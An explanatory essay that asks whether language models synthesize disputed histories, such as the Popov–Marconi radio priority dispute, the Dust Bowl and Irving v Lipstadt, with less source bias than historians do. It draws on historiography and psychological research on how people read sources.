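# Do language models synthesize contested histories with less source bias than people?

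## What is being compared when a model and a historian write about a disputed past?

A contested history is a past event or process that organised groups or scholars describe in incompatible ways. Most of the well-known cases are wars and border disputes, but some concern inventions, and the invention of radio is a well-documented example. Americans and Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi, who applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896 and built a company on it. Russians credit Alexander Popov, an instructor at the naval school in Kronstadt, who demonstrated a receiver for radio waves to a learned society in St Petersburg on 7 May 1895. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about such disputes. Some people hold that they weigh the rival accounts more evenly than a human expert does. Testing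 that claim requires knowing what the expert and the model each do with the sources.

Two careful writers can reach different answers from much the same material. Theodore Hannah used Soviet encyclopaedias and textbooks as well as English-language histories for *Did Popov Invent Radio?* (1960), an article in the American magazine Electronics World. Hannah concludes that neither Popov nor Marconi invented radio. Popov built his receiver to record lightning, when there was no transmitter near St Petersburg, whereas Marconi made wireless work for communication and sent a signal across the Atlantic in 1901. Borisova (2019), in *Russian Disagreements about A.S. Popov's Priority in the Radio Invention*, credits Popov because he had the circuit first, though Marconi later arrived at a similar one independently. Borisova, who works at the Popov museum of communications in St Petersburg, readily concedes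 that Russian workshops could not compete with the foreign firms.

The two writers differ mainly over which dates count. Hannah dates Marconi's invention from private experiments near Bologna, which he places in the summer of 1894, before Popov's demonstration. Borisova quotes the physicist V.K. Lebedinsky, who dated it from the first public demonstration of Marconi's circuit, in June 1897, two years after Popov's. Hannah mentions in a footnote that no description of Marconi's system appeared in print until June 1897. Neither writer had to invent facts to reach a different account, because the Russian case relies heavily on the delay in making Marconi's work public and the American one mentions it only in passing.

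Each of these accounts is a narrative, meaning that it selects facts about the past and connects them into a story with causes, agents and a moral. Hannah's moral is that an invention starts to count when somebody makes it useful, while Borisova's is that Russia was proud of coming first and did little to keep its lead. A synthesis is a single text written from several sources that may disagree, such as these two articles.

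Source bias means giving a source more or less weight in a synthesis than its evidence warrants. It differs from bias in the source itself. Hannah describes a Soviet encyclopaedia entry of 1954 that dismissed Marconi as an opportunist who had patented a copy of Popov's device. A writer who checks that entry against the record and then gives it little weight shows no source bias. A writer who discounts Borisova because a Popov museum employs her, without looking at her dates, does. Unequal treatment is therefore not enough to convict anyone, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) makes the same point about politics: an accurate answer can look biased when the facts favour one side. (Search engineers also use "source bias" for something else, a search system's preference for machine-written text over human-written text.)

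### The historian's steps

Historians have long relied on archival research, textual analysis and collecting data by hand, according to a blog post on AI from the Institute of Historical Research (2025). For a dispute like the one over radio, they find the sources and criticise them by asking who wrote each one, when, for whom and how the writer could know. They then compare the sources and write up the result.

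The Russian Physical-Chemical Society once did something close to this. In 1908 a military engineer, D.M. Sokoltsov, used its journal to call Popov's priority an "old patriotic fairy tale". The society appointed a commission, which exchanged letters with the foreign pioneers Branly, Righi and Lodge and examined the documents on Popov's work. The commission decided in Popov's favor, and also observed that several people often have the same idea independently and that each can fairly be called an inventor. Borisova applies source criticism to Sokoltsov himself, noting that he served in the army, which was on bad terms with Popov's navy, and that he had helped equip radio companies for the war with Japan with sets bought in haste from Marconi.

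Source criticism can change which facts a historian accepts, as well as the verdict. Hannah reports that on 24 March 1896 Popov sent the words "Heinrich Hertz" by wireless over about 600 feet, which would be an early message by any standard. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Popov* treats the story as unverifiable, because the Russian navy commissioned the experiment and kept it secret for years.

### How a model writes from sources

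Developers train a language model by gathering an enormous body of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. At every position, the model assigns each possible token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, P(next token | preceding tokens). Taha Yasseri writes in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* that the training text includes social media, books, news articles and Wikipedia. The weights blend these texts instead of storing each one separately. The model tends to assign a higher probability to a claim that many texts repeat, and it often cannot trace a sentence back to its source.

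Developers then tune the model towards answers that people approve of. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Companies also train models towards written principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for responses that fit written traits, including a reluctance to take strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. This tuning probably makes answers calmer and more balanced in tone. It does less to improve how the model weighs evidence, because a rater who has never read about Popov can judge little more than whether a paragraph sounds fair. Human institutions also write this kind of balanced prose. The plaque in St Petersburg whose text appears in ETHW's *Popov's Contribution to the Development of Wireless Communication, 1895* credits Popov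 with "a significant contribution" and does not use the word "invented".

When a user asks who invented radio, the model may answer from its weights alone. Many systems add retrieval, which searches for documents and gives some of them to the model. These go into the context window, the text that the model can take into account while it writes, along with the developer's instructions, the user's question, and the answer so far. The model generates its synthesis token by token, usually with some randomness, so two runs of the same question can differ. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found high variability across identical runs even among top-tier models.

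Retrieval corresponds to the historian's search for sources, and generation to comparing them and writing up the results. Neither step requires source criticism, though a model may well remark that a document comes from a Soviet encyclopaedia if its training or instructions lead it to. Agents, which are models that run searches and other software in a loop, have narrowed this gap. By autumn 2026 they could look for literature, take notes, draft a paper and check its quotations as separate stages.

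A test of "the model" may also cover only part of this chain. OpenAI excludes web search from its evaluation in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, on the ground that retrieval and source selection are separate systems. That is reasonable for engineering, but even a perfectly neutral model would write a lopsided history of radio from ten documents that all favoured Marconi. Anthropic also reports that the system prompt, the standing text placed before every conversation, can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers, and that business customers can configure the model to reflect their own values. A historian should therefore be compared with a particular configuration of a model. Werner (2026) compares such configurations in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, a pilot study of school-type historical narratives.

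### Three versions of the claim

People who call models fairer than historians may mean that models have no loyalty to a nation or a career, that they can read more sources in more languages, or that they apply one standard consistently. Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

The radio dispute shows why freedom from loyalty is appealing. In 1974 the Soviet journal *Radiotekhnika* marked Marconi's centenary with an article that its editor, N.I. Chistyakov, had shortened in a hurry. The shortened version mentioned Popov only once, in a list of pioneers. By Borisova's account, the radio society removed Chistyakov as editor in February 1975, and the article's author lost his post as a university lecturer. After censorship eased in the late 1980s, Chistyakov became a leading opponent of Popov's priority, and Borisova suspects that his treatment was the reason. This kind of pressure,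 which a model doesn't face because it has no post to lose, distorted the record in Popov's favor and later, perhaps, against him.

Elon Musk promoted Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of AI-generated articles that his company xAI launched in October 2025, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Fortune (2025) reported that he called it a product from which developers had worked to "purge out the propaganda". *Is the world ready for Grokipedia?* quotes his vow that it would deliver "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". *Cultural biases of large language models and humans in historical interpretation* (2025) makes a more modest claim. It compares people and models as annotators of short historical texts, and attributes human disagreement to personal bias and disagreement among models to skipped information or hallucination (invented content).

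A model with no loyalties of its own can still reproduce other people's. Yasseri doubts that an AI encyclopedia can escape the bias of its data, and Grokipedia's sources include Wikipedia. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) conclude that models from different companies and countries have different national biases towards world leaders and countries. Celli and Samal, in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, worry that societies that depend on foreign-built models for their own history might get a deliberately slanted account.

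Historians most readily defend the version of the claim that rests on wider reading. In *The leading AI models are now good historians* (2025), the historian Benjamin Breen reports that GPT-4o and o1 transcribed and translated early modern manuscripts well and suggested relevant books he had not known. Xiao and Gao (2026), in *AI Historiographical Thinking*, describe AI as breaking through language barriers. One of their examples is Ithaca, a model that restores damaged Greek inscriptions. It was 62 per cent accurate alone and 72 per cent accurate when a historian worked with it. Filling gaps in an inscription is very different from weighing two accounts of a war, but the result suggests that the comparison should also include historians who use a model.

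Reading sources in more than one language would help with the history of radio. An English reader may find Susskind's *Popov and the Beginnings of Radiotelegraphy* (1962), a critical review of the official Soviet position, and never learn that the Soviet radio society published a rebuttal in Russian a year later. A model could draw on both. But according to Borisova, that rebuttal became the approved version, and reviewers stopped departures from it before publication until the mid-1980s. Two decades of Soviet texts therefore repeat one account, and a model that treated each text as independent evidence would give that account far too much weight.

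Historians who welcome the tools still have reservations about their breadth. Xiao and Gao object that training text is mostly English and Western in outlook, and they warn of an "AI imperialism" that marginalises other histories. Breen argues that the data and the human training both push models toward the median view. The models he tried are now old, but his objection is more about how developers build models than how capable they are. Scholars also disagree about whether AI should write history as well as read sources. The Australian historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington wants the profession to recognise AI systems as makers of history, while most scholars, according to Xiao and Gao's survey of the debate, see them as an aid and not a replacement. Frédéric Clavert and Finola Finn make a similar distinction in the Luxembourg Centre for Contemporary and Digital History's *Artificial intelligence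 and history* (2026), where they say that AI can improve access to sources but that using it to create a narrative raises many open questions.

AI companies promise consistency. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its evidence on consistency comes from judge models, which are language models used to grade other models' answers. Anthropic found that two judge models from different companies agreed on even-handedness in 92 per cent of cases, while human raters agreed in 85 per cent in a similar exercise. This supports the claim that models apply a written standard more uniformly than people do. It doesn't show whether they apply it correctly, because two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The test also dealt mainly with current American politics, but researchers have used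 judge models on history too. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two judge models from different developers to classify some 76,000 answers about disputed inventions, including radio.

Other findings cast doubt even on the models' uniformity. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models change their judgment of an identical text when told who wrote it, with a strong bias against Chinese authorship. A historian weighing sources nearly always has this information. A Cornell historian quoted in Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* complains that AI systems are good at coherence but falter at contradiction. Similarly, *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of five language editions, found that models given conflicting national narratives under standard prompts tried to resolve the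 conflict by choosing a side.

The same study shows that a shared rule may settle little. Wikipedia asks all its editors for a neutral point of view, but its language editions still describe the same wars and territorial disputes in fundamentally different ways, because editors often rely on their own national historians. The dispute over who invented radio raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A person or a model could judge Popov and Marconi by exactly the same test but would still have to choose the test. The first public demonstration favours Popov, while the first message across an ocean favours Marconi.

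## What would an even-handed account of a disputed past be?

The choice between a first demonstration and a first useful message is a small example of a problem historians have argued about for two centuries, usually under the name of objectivity.

### The ideal of objectivity and its critics

In the preface to his first history, published in 1824, Leopold von Ranke wrote that the book "seeks only to show what actually happened" (English translation in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents). He declined the task that others had given history, of judging the past and instructing the present. He would work from memoirs, diaries, letters, ambassadors' reports and other original accounts.

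Ranke may have meant less by this than his admirers thought. Richard Evans, in *In Defence of History*, prefers the translation "how it essentially was", because Ranke wanted to understand the past from within as well as collect facts about it. Eskildsen, a historian at Roskilde University, adds that Ranke's refusal to judge followed a tradition of Enlightenment scholars.

American historians of the later nineteenth century took the ideal further. Tropics of Meta's *O Ye Biased Professors!* (2019) describes how they hoped to find rules of historical change by reading primary sources dispassionately, much as astronomers had found the laws of nature, and expected a historian to be as evenhanded as a judge. Maza quotes Edward Potts Cheyney, who told the American Historical Association in 1901 that historians should collect facts, view them objectively and "arrange them as the facts themselves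 demanded". The arranging is difficult because the same facts can fit more than one account. The dates of Popov's and Marconi's experiments are fairly well known, but they don't require a historian to tell either the Russian or the American story.

Peter Novick, a historian at the University of Chicago, wrote the history of this ideal in *That Noble Dream* (1988). He dates the start of its decline to the First World War. American professors had prided themselves on the detachment that set them apart from superpatriotic amateurs, but many of them wrote propaganda for the war. Between the wars, Carl Becker and Charles Beard argued that historians' own times and purposes shape what they select. Novick describes these "relativists" as a minority who offered criticisms and some practical suggestions but no overall philosophy. In 1991 he bluntly told his colleagues to "disregard far-reaching claims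 to objectivity" and to settle for being interesting or suggestive, according to HNN's *Peter Novick also challenged historians' assumptions in 1988 book*.

If Novick was right, it makes little sense to ask whether a person or a model is more even-handed, since there would be nothing to measure either of them against. Thomas Haskell disagreed in *Objectivity Is Not Neutrality*, an essay on Novick that became the title piece of a 1998 book. He argued that a historian can hold strong convictions and still be objective, and that objectivity requires self-discipline. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Reluctant Historian* quotes his list of what this involves: giving up wishful thinking, taking in bad news, dropping pleasing interpretations that fail elementary tests of evidence and logic, and setting one's own views aside long enough to understand a rival's from the inside, even when they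 seem repugnant. In a longer extract that Stackhouse recommends, Haskell adds that these habits take detachment. He also thought that Novick practised this detachment in his own book while arguing against it.

According to a reviewer in Books and Culture, Haskell argued against both moral absolutists and postmodernists. The absolutists feared that any concession to the historian's own standpoint would destroy truth, while postmodernists such as Michel Foucault tied claims to knowledge to power. Haskell's middle position treats objectivity as a way of behaving towards evidence and opponents. A reader can look for that behaviour in a text without knowing what its author believes or whether the author has beliefs at all.

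A historian who behaves well still has to choose which story to tell. Hayden White argued in *Metahistory* (1973) that historians fit events into one of four kinds of plot: romance, comedy, tragedy or satire. The York Historian's *Hayden White* (2017) explains that in a comedy opposing forces are reconciled and the world is better for the conflict, whereas a tragedy reminds people of their limits. Historians turn a list of events into a plot by playing up some events and playing down others. The French Revolution could thus be a romance for Jules Michelet and a tragedy for Alexis de Tocqueville. White held that nothing in the events themselves decides between the two, and that the historian imposes the plot.

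Critics think White proved less than he claimed. *Stories About History* (2002), an essay in the philosophy of education, accepts his view that all history writing involves interpretation but rejects his more relativist conclusions as unjustified. White himself later suggested that some plots don't suit some events, giving the example that a historian would find it very hard to tell the story of the Third Reich as a comedy. So the evidence rules out some stories, but it often fits more than one. The best-known example comes from American environmental history.

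### The Dust Bowl told twice

Paul Bonnifield's *The Dust Bowl: Men, Dirt, and Depression* and Donald Worster's *Dust Bowl: The Southern Plains in the 1930s* both appeared in 1979. They cover the years of drought and dust storms that struck the southern Great Plains of the United States in the 1930s. William Cronon compared the two books in his 1992 article "A Place for Stories". He observed that the two historians had studied many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts, yet their conclusions could hardly have been more different.

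Bonnifield tells a story of endurance. The rains fail through nobody's fault, and the people of the plains struggle to keep their farms and towns despite the weather and government planners who think much of the land should go back to grass. Most of them stay, and their resourcefulness carries them through to better years. Worster sees a failure instead. Farmers treat the land as capital and plough up dry grassland to sell wheat, so when an ordinary drought arrives, no sod is left to hold the soil. He blames the storms on a culture that set out to get everything it could from the land, and he thinks the New Deal's remedies were not fundamental enough to change it.

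Both accounts include the drought, the ploughing and the government programmes, but give them different roles. Bonnifield's book portrays federal planners as meddlers, while Worster's portrays them as timid reformers. The starting point matters too, because ploughing looks like the start of the trouble in a story that opens on unbroken grass, whereas the drought looks like an interruption in one that opens with settlers building farms.

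Cronon took much of this from White but proposed limits on the stories historians can tell: a history must not contradict known facts, a history of the land must make ecological sense, and historians write within communities whose members will criticise them. A history of steady progress on the plains that never mentioned the Dust Bowl would fail these tests, while Bonnifield's and Worster's histories both pass. Worster's values are plain to see, but that does not count against him. In *The Virtuous Circle of Facts and Values in the New Western History*, Kearns describes Worster and Cronon as unusually open about the political motives behind their questions, and argues that facts and values in such work should reinforce each other.

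A writer could synthesize the two books by keeping only the facts that both authors accept and dropping the plots. The result would be uncontroversial, but it would be a chronicle, and its readers would not learn why the soil blew or why people still argue about it. The writer could instead tell each story in turn under its author's name. That would be fair, but it wouldn't help readers weigh one story against the other.

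A better synthesis would sort out what the two disagree about. Part of the disagreement is over how much of the dust came from ploughing and how much from drought, and soil surveys and weather records provide evidence on that. Whether the farmers were admirable is hardly in dispute, since people can bravely endure a disaster that their own methods helped to cause. Archives can't settle where the story should begin and end, or whether it is finally about courage or greed, but a synthesis can explain that this choice exists and how each author made it.

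### Irving v Penguin and Lipstadt

The Dust Bowl is an easy example because both historians were honest. David Irving, a British author of more than thirty books, most of them about the Second World War, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher Penguin for libel over *Denying the Holocaust*. Lipstadt had described him in the book as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence to make Hitler look better. The encyclopedia entry *Irving V. Lipstadt* says Irving chose to sue in England because English law required the defendants to prove that this was true. The case involved thirty-two days in court and six expert reports, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

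Mr Justice Gray heard *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* without a jury. He stressed that deciding what had happened under the Nazis was a task for historians, and that his own task was to decide how Irving had treated the available evidence (Gray, 2000). This is very nearly the question of source bias. Gray examined nineteen passages in which, according to the defence experts led by Richard Evans, Irving had distorted the sources, and he found their criticisms "almost invariably well-founded".

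In one passage about Kristallnacht, the pogrom of November 1938, Irving had written that Hitler was "totally unaware" of what his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, had done. Irving relied on what Hitler's adjutants told him many years later, and he left out a telegram from that night suggesting that Hitler knew and approved.

Irving's figures for the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 are an even clearer case. They drew on a copy of a German order of the day which implied that the dead might number 250,000. Irving called the order spurious in 1963, before he had seen a copy, and a Dresden archivist warned him that it was a forgery. He still accepted a copy as genuine in 1964 and printed it without reservations in a 1966 edition of his book. The genuine order gave about 25,000. Irving wrote to *The Times* to report the lower figure, and Gray gave him credit for this, but in the 1990s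 he was still putting the toll at 100,000 or more.

Gray inferred from the pattern of Irving's mistakes that most were deliberate. Historians misread documents all the time, he wrote, but honest errors should fall on both sides, and he could find none of Irving's that made Hitler look worse. Irving also applied a double standard, being highly sceptical of Auschwitz survivors but taking the word of Hitler's staff with little question.

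An account that gave Irving and Evans equal space and concluded that historians disagree would mislead its readers badly. This would be false balance, which means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. Gray gave both parties the same hearing and ruled for the defendants because the evidence strongly favoured them. He praised Irving's archival research and his knowledge of the war. He wrote that he had set aside his assumption that the evidence for mass gassing at Auschwitz was compelling, and he conceded that the surviving plans and letters contain little clear proof and that some witnesses exaggerated. When Irving argued that photographs showed no holes in a gas chamber's roof, Gray said that the argument deserved to be taken seriously and spent a long paragraph explaining why it failed. He also found against the defendants on a side issue, Lipstadt's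 claim that Irving had broken an agreement with a Moscow archive.

### Four standards

The two cases suggest four things people might mean by an even-handed synthesis. It could give each side equal space, space in proportion to the sources the writer was given, or space in proportion to the evidence. Or it could be an account that each side would accept as a fair statement of its view. Space here includes prominence and detail as well as word count, since a writer can bury a claim in a long final paragraph.

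Suppose the writer has one book from each side of the Dust Bowl dispute and five texts on Dresden. Four of the five repeat a death toll above 100,000 that goes back to the forged order, and one gives the official figure.

| Standard | Dust Bowl | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half to each story | Half to each death toll |
| Proportion to the sources supplied | Half to each story | Four-fifths to the inflated toll |
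| Proportion to the evidence | Depends on the soil and weather records; no answer on the choice of plot | The official toll as fact, the inflated one as an error |
| Acceptance by each side | Each story in terms that its author would recognise | Irving's reasons in full, with the verdict left open |

When the sources are two honest books, the standards lead to nearly the same account, which may be why people seldom say which standard they mean. For Dresden, they lead to four different accounts. A language model that summarised the five texts faithfully would meet one standard and fail another, so whether it is fairer than a historian could depend on the standard used.

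The main advantage of giving each side equal space is that it needs no judgement. A writer who can't be trusted to weigh the evidence can still count paragraphs, and readers can check the count. Equal space also protects a side that has had fewer historians or smaller publishers but might have a good case. It works well for Bonnifield and Worster.

Giving each side equal space works only if somebody has already decided what the sides are. In the dispute over who invented radio, a writer who adds Oliver Lodge and Édouard Branly as claimants cuts Popov's share from a half to a quarter without learning anything new about him. Worse, anyone can get half the page by making up a position. The rule still appeals to beginners. In the comments at U.S. Intellectual History Blog, a teacher describes introducing students to the Dunning School, a group of early twentieth-century historians whose account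 of the years after the American Civil War was openly racist. Most of the class wanted to take all sides and weigh them equally. The post's author replied that this was more a mistake of method than of morals, because the students did not yet understand how historians deal with evidence.

One standard is to give each view weight in proportion to its place in the sources supplied. Someone who hands a writer ten documents and asks for a summary usually wants to know what is in them. Following the documents keeps the writer's own opinions out, and the person who supplied them can check every sentence. This standard naturally suits a model that answers from retrieved texts.

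The objection to weighting documents proportionally is that whoever picks them determines the account. Counting also treats copies as independent sources, so one forgery repeated in four books outweighs an official report. And a count misses the reasons a source may omit something. Irving pointed out that neither the Auschwitz death registers nor the camp's coded reports to Berlin, which British codebreakers had read, mention gassings. Gray answered that both covered only registered prisoners, while the guards sent most of the people they gassed straight from the trains without registering them. A writer who weighted documents proportionally would have wrongly counted both large sets of records as evidence against the gassings.

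**Proportion to the evidence** is the only one of these standards that concerns whether the account is right, and it is the one that source bias violates. It also works when each piece of evidence is weak on its own. Gray accepted that each kind of evidence about Auschwitz was flawed, but the plans, the letters and the witnesses supported one another, and he saw no sign that the witnesses had copied from each other. He concluded that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt the mass gassings.

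Someone has to weigh the evidence, and a biased writer will do it badly while claiming to follow the documents, as Irving did. A court can spend thirty-two days weighing it and hear experts under cross-examination, which few readers or writers can do. Evidence also cannot settle whether the Dust Bowl was a story of courage. A more practical problem is that the length given to a claim is a poor measure of its support. Stating that about 25,000 people died in Dresden takes a sentence, while explaining why a document that says otherwise is a forgery takes several paragraphs. Gray gave page after page to arguments he rejected, and this was part of what made his judgment fair.

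One standard is **acceptance by each side**, meaning that the people who hold a view recognise it in the account's description. They can spot a caricature that word counts would miss. This standard is the closest to Haskell's, because a writer has to understand a rival's position from the inside to describe it in a way its holders will recognise. An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy called this skill "writing for the enemy". A writer can meet the standard and still disagree with the position. Irving never accepted the verdict against him, and the Court of Appeal rejected his attempt to challenge it in July 2001 (Pill, *Appeal*), but his refusal to accept the verdict does not make Gray's summary of his arguments unfair.

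Still, a determined partisan can reject any description that stops short of agreement, and it is often unclear who speaks for a side. Chistyakov and Borisova are both Russian and would give different accounts of Popov. People also change their views. Irving came to court denying there had been any gas chambers at Auschwitz, but during the trial he accepted that the Nazis had gassed Jews there "on some scale". Above all, two statements, each approved by the side it describes, are not a synthesis, because nobody has yet compared them.

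### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia has turned these ideas into instructions for thousands of volunteers. Under its rule of due weight, editors should cover every significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity with editors or the public. They should usually leave out views held by only a tiny minority, except in articles about those views. The policy illustrates false balance with a sentence in which the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal calls the Holocaust a programme of extermination and Irving disputes this. Such a sentence would make a near-universal view and a fringe one look like two activists' opinions.

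This is also proportion to the sources, except that editors first decide which publications are reliable and count only those. Filtering achieves much of what weighing the evidence would, without requiring volunteers to rule on the past themselves. It would probably exclude the four Dresden texts, out of five, that rest on the forgery, as long as other historians had already exposed the forgery.

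Due weight follows the balance of published opinion even where that opinion is wrong. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged this in 2003, when he advised people who could prove a theory that few or none believe to take their proof elsewhere. This policy is sensible for an encyclopedia, but an editor in the Soviet Union of the 1970s could have applied it perfectly and still produced the approved story of Popov.

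Wikipedia's editors also borrow from the other standards. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page says that when a significant number of interested people disagree, an article should present the dispute fairly, however wrong one party seems. This comes close to asking for a statement that each side would accept. The page also warns, and White and Cronon would have agreed, that an article can be biased even if it presents every fact fairly, because its author chose which facts to include.

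The most defensible way to write a contested history is probably to state each side's case so that its holders would recognise it, weigh the factual claims by the evidence, and leave the choice of plot open where the evidence doesn't settle it. Gray's judgment approximates this combination. This approach is much harder than giving each side equal space because it makes source criticism central again, and a writer who criticises sources badly can still produce an account that looks fair.

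## How biased are historians and other human readers of sources?

In the best-known psychological study of how historians criticise sources, Sam Wineburg gave eight historians and eight final-year school pupils the same eight documents about the fighting at Lexington, Massachusetts, on 19 April 1775, which opened the American Revolutionary War. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) describes how he taught them to think aloud as they read so that he could follow their reasoning. The documents contradicted one another. Most were eyewitness reports and other papers of the time, but he also included a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel.

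The pupils were good students who had taken four years of history, but they usually read each page from top to bottom, whereas the historians nearly always looked first at who had written it. One historian of America read a claim that the colonists were drawn up in "regular order" and remembered that an earlier document had described their formation. When he turned back and saw that the document was from a novel, he laughed and dropped the detail.

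At the end, Wineburg asked everyone to rank the documents by trustworthiness. In an article for the American Historical Association (1992), he reports that the historians' rankings correlated with one another at 0.65 on average and the pupils' at 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. All eight historians, but no pupils, gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted losing control of his men. The historians put the textbook last, below the novel, because the textbook described the farmers at Lexington as standing their ground, which neither side's witnesses describe. Three pupils ranked the textbook at or near the top, and one called it "straight information".

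Knowing the period explains little of this gap. Four of the historians worked on other subjects, such as medieval or Asian history, and averaged only 35 per cent on a quiz about the American Revolution. They still read the sources much as their colleagues did. The medievalist noticed that the textbook put "rebels" in quotation marks and made heroes of the farmers. Source criticism therefore seems to be a habit that historians can apply to an unfamiliar dispute, but that people don't pick up just from being around history. When Waring and Cowgill partly repeated the study in *Historical Thinking*, with teachers in place of the historians, both the teachers and their students were weak at analysing the sources.

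The Lexington study is limited evidence about bias, though. Wineburg deliberately chose documents with no right answer, so the correlation of 0.65 measures how far historians share a standard, which could be wrong. The group was also very small, and few people now have much at stake in who fired first at Lexington.

### When the footnotes mislead

In 2010 the Washington Post reported that a Virginia fourth-grade textbook claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, some in two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports the claim. The textbook's author, Joy Masoff, said she had done her research on the internet, where her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) open *Lateral Reading* with this case, then ask whether trained historians would do better online.

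Wineburg and McGrew watched ten history professors, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and could look at anything else on the web. They scored two points for a correct and specific description of the organisation, one for a vague or undecided answer and none for a wrong one.

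On the splinter group's site, every fact-checker scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Five of the ten historians would not say clearly which site was more reliable, and seven never tried to find out who was behind either organisation. Seven historians commented on the references at the end of the splinter group's article, usually as a reason to trust it, and one said "I can trust this site" after looking over the footnotes.

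The fact-checkers left the article after about half a minute on average, opened new browser tabs and looked up what other people had written about the organisation, a method that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The method worked equally well on an article arguing that higher minimum wages would lead to job losses. The site named a research institute as its parent, and all ten fact-checkers traced the institute to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Six historians also did so, but took nearly twice as long. One historian tried to search for the site by name, but the way she typed it returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

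This is source bias in the strict sense, because the historians trusted the site for looking like scholarship. Treating the two paediatric groups as about equally reliable also comes close to false balance. The tests were hard on historians in some ways, since they had a few minutes where they would normally take weeks, the topics were current politics, and fact-checkers vet websites all day. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's later explanation of the mistake, that citation in scholarly publishing has "overlapping safeguards" which an unfamiliar website lacks. Historians can usually take a footnote as a good sign because editors and reviewers have already filtered most of what they read, so part of what looks like one historian's judgment is the work of those editors and reviewers.

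### Readers who already have a view

The historians had no obvious reason to favour either paediatric group, but readers of a contested history often want one side to be right. Experiments suggest that this preference affects what they take in as well as what they conclude.

The psychologists Maier and Richter had undergraduates read texts on opposite sides of scientific controversies, then tested whether they recognised what followed from each text, which requires understanding it and not just remembering its words. When students read all the texts for one side before those for the other, they understood the side they already agreed with better than the opposing side by 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large difference. The difference disappeared when the texts for and against alternated. In a later experiment, students read one text on each side of a dispute over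 vaccination. Every group again understood the side they agreed with better, except the one that had received both training in handling conflicting texts and encouraging feedback.

In Maier and Richter's explanation, people check each sentence against what they already believe, more or less automatically, and then spend most of their effort on whatever seems plausible, so readers can be biased without being stubborn. *More than true or false* describes experiments in which this check interfered with an unrelated task. Readers who only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly were slower to say yes when the sentence it ended was false, and researchers have found similar effects with opinions that the reader rejects. Readers can't decide to stop this check. Working through an unwelcome argument is a second, slower step that depends on motivation and knowledge.

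It is unclear whether historians are less biased than other readers. Both knowledge and the reading task affect bias. In one pair of experiments, poorly informed readers recalled more of the arguments they agreed with, while well-informed readers recalled the two sides about equally. Students who expected to write a summary spent longer on the text they agreed with, but those who expected to write an argument divided their time evenly. Historians know a lot and write arguments for a living, so they should be less affected than undergraduates. But they also hold strong views about their own subjects, and readers with strong views rely most on sources that agree with them. These experiments used topics such as vaccination, organic food and mobile phones, so they don't show which of these effects is stronger for a specialist writing about a war.

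### The order of the evidence

People can also give too much weight to the last thing they read, which psychologists call a recency effect. It is the opposite of a primacy effect, and both are human counterparts of the position bias that engineers test for in language models.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a widely used model of it in 1992. They assumed that people hold a current belief and adjust it each time they meet new evidence, and that the size of the adjustment depends on how much room there is to move. In a simplified version, B is the belief that a claim is true, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of a new piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1:

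- evidence for the claim: new B = B + s(1 − B)
- evidence against the claim: new B = B − sB

Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 and meets two accounts of equal strength, 0.5, on opposite sides. If the favourable account comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the hostile account comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The order decides which side the reader ends up on, because an account shifts belief more when it contradicts the reader's current leaning. In this model, order matters only when the evidence conflicts, as it does in every contested history.

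Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that in short, simple tasks, people who update their judgment after every item would give more weight to later items (a recency effect), while people who judge once at the end would give more weight to earlier ones (a primacy effect). In complex tasks they expected recency in both groups. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), tested this on 159 people who read a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for each side. People who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67 per cent when the prosecution came last and at 48 per cent when the defence did. Among people who judged each side's evidence as a whole, Qiao and Lagnado found no reliable difference, contrary to the prediction for complex tasks. They suggest that these people built a single story out of all the evidence, so its order mattered less.

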